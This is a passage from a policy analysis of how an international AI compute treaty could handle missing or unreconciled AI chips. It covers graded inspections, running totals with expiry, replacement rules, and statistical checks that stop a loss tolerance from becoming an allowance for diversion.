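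### A graded response

An agreement could search for every missing chip without accusing a government over each one. For export controls, Avellar proposes moving from remote checks to inspections, then to an investigation, and to enforcement only if the investigation confirms a violation. The draft treaty's procedure starts later, when one government formally raises a concern about another. The table combines the two and fills the gaps with design options that do not come from published work.

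| Step | Possible rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The operator reports a missing chip within 7 days, or a missing rack within 24 hours | Design option |
| Search | The operator has 30 days to find it and must preserve records and camera footage | Design option |
| Evidence review | Inspectors class the chip as found, a documented loss or unreconciled | Design option |
| Charge | Inspectors add each unreconciled chip to a running national total in H100-equivalents | Design option |
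| Inspection | Extra remote checks at a quarter of the ceiling, site visits at half, short-notice visits above it | Order of checks from Avellar, fractions a design option |
| Finding | A governing council decides whether there was a breach | Scher and colleagues |

With a ceiling of 500 chips, the honest country would reach the first inspection trigger in five months and the second in ten. That is tolerable because a site visit isn't an accusation and more visits should reduce the losses.

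The deadlines should depend on how quickly the missing chips could be used. According to Cochran, the IAEA does this for nuclear material. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year, because each takes a state longer than the last to turn into bomb parts. Cochran still thinks a month is too long for plutonium metal, which a prepared state could shape into parts in 7 to 10 days, and that none of these times leaves room for diplomacy. One missing H100 would take decades to do the amount of training the draft treaty bans, so a month's search does no harm, but 1,000 would take only 12 days. A loss of that size should therefore trigger an inspection immediately, while the search is still under way.

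The evidence review sorts chips into categories, and it also makes the operator commit to an explanation that inspectors can check against other records. Inspectors can learn more from a specific false explanation than from silence. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, although according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid.

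Inspections need an automatic trigger, because officials are reluctant to order them. The IAEA can make special inspections, but Baker reports that in practice people consider them appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation, so the agency rarely uses them. It didn't make one in Syria after Israel bombed a building that news reports described as a possible reactor. The draft treaty may have a worse version of this problem. Once its Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the country has 24 hours to grant access, and officials can search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the council has to agree by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

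The obvious country to hold responsible for a missing chip is the one that hosts the site. Baker notes that an agreement among more than two countries has to establish who broke it, and suggests that investigators could link a violation to a particular site or vehicle, its owner and the host country. Thefts complicate this because a foreign gang or another government might be responsible. Baker proposes requiring better security along the whole supply chain, which would make it harder to steal chips unnoticed and give operators more evidence when they report a theft.

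When a country exceeds its ceiling and nobody has evidence of diversion, an agreement could require it to accept more inspectors and switch off some of its chips, without finding that it had diverted any. Clearing the country would make the ceiling meaningless, while finding it guilty would punish poor bookkeeping as cheating. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement has a similar provision, which lets the IAEA's board report a state when the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion. Losing the use of 500 H100s, which cost about $16 million, would be a weak penalty by itself, but constant inspections would make any future diversion harder.

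The United States had no such sequence ready for Megaspeed. The blacklisting Shilov reported came 17 months after American officials inspected the company. If somebody had diverted the 50,000 unreconciled chips, they could have repeated Grok 4's training four times in those 17 months.

### Running totals, write-offs and replacements

If entries on the running total never expire, every honest country eventually reaches any fixed ceiling. The imaginary country would pass 2,000 in less than seven years. A rolling five-year window solves this, because the country's honest total would level off at 1,500. But it also lets a patient diverter continue for as long as the agreement lasts. Someone could take 100 chips a year without exceeding the 2,000 ceiling and have 1,500 after 15 years, although the total would never include more than 500 of them.

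Baker argues that an agreement could require owners to store old chips until they were unusable or obsolete, instead of supervising their destruction. Missing chips would also become obsolete, but this is only weak support for expiry, because most of them would still work after five years. The draft treaty's limits on research would also slow obsolescence, so old chips would hold their value longest under the strictest agreement.

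A better design would keep two lists. The first would count towards the ceiling, and an unreconciled chip would come off it after five years if inspectors had found nothing suspicious at the site. The second would keep the chip's serial number permanently, so that inspectors could recognise the chip if it surfaced and estimate how many old chips might still be working. Chips documented as stolen should go on the second list from the start.

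A missing chip that turns up in a cupboard should come off the total, but the chip-hours for the time it was missing could stay on the record unless a seal or a dated photograph showed that it had been idle. If finding chips erased the whole entry, an operator could report 500 missing, run them in secret for six months and then report them found. Those chips could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, eight times the draft treaty's limit. If a chip surfaces in an undeclared data centre, or after the operator certified its destruction, it should stay on the total and inspectors should reopen the operator's other cases.

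Replacement rules could also discourage false claims of failure. If a maker sent a new chip only after the old one arrived at a monitored depot, an operator who claimed a failure but kept the chip would get no replacement. Sealed spares at each large site would spare honest operators a long wait, since they could open one when they handed over the broken board. This rule appears in no published proposal, though it fits the draft treaty's requirement that officials approve every chip transfer. It would work only alongside a limit on new chips, because an operator with money could otherwise order more. The draft provides for such a limit, a cap on yearly production that would leave room to replace ageing chips.

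Some operators will have no warranty and no reason to return a failed board. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. If 2% of the country's chips broke each year and the government paid a tenth of the price of a new H100, the scheme would cost about $63 million a year, or around 0.2% of the value of the fleet.

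### Stopping a tolerance from becoming an allowance

A government that knows the ceiling is 500 could take a few hundred chips without a finding against it. The simplest defence is to apply the ceiling only to unexplained losses. If inspectors prove that a government diverted even one chip, that is a breach. They would also search for every missing chip, even when the total is below the ceiling, so a diverter would have to survive an investigation each time.

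Negotiators could keep the inspection triggers secret, or let inspectors draw them at random each year, so that a diverter couldn't be sure of taking 100 chips without prompting an inspection. But governments would be unlikely to accept a secret definition of a breach, and they might suspect inspectors of changing it. Negotiators could meet most of that objection by publishing the ceiling on unreconciled chips and randomising only the inspections below it.

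An agreement can also lower its ceiling as record-keeping improves. If a country's unreconciled losses fell from 300 chips a year to 100, there would be no reason to keep accepting 300. But a country that expected this would have a reason to overstate its losses slightly each year. Basing its limit on other countries' results would remove most of that incentive, provided enough of them had similar data centres and they didn't all exaggerate.

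Inspectors could also look at which chips are missing. Honest losses should roughly match the mix of chips on site, perhaps with more spares and old boards, while a diverter would prefer the newest chips. Suppose a site holds equal numbers of H100s and B200s, and 27 of its 30 unreconciled chips are B200s. If chips went missing one at a time and at random, a split at least that skewed towards B200s would happen about once in 240,000 cases. But innocently losing three eight-chip servers could produce nearly the same result, so inspectors would need to ask how many separate incidents there were. At Megaspeed, the newest chips were the ones Nvidia mostly didn't find.
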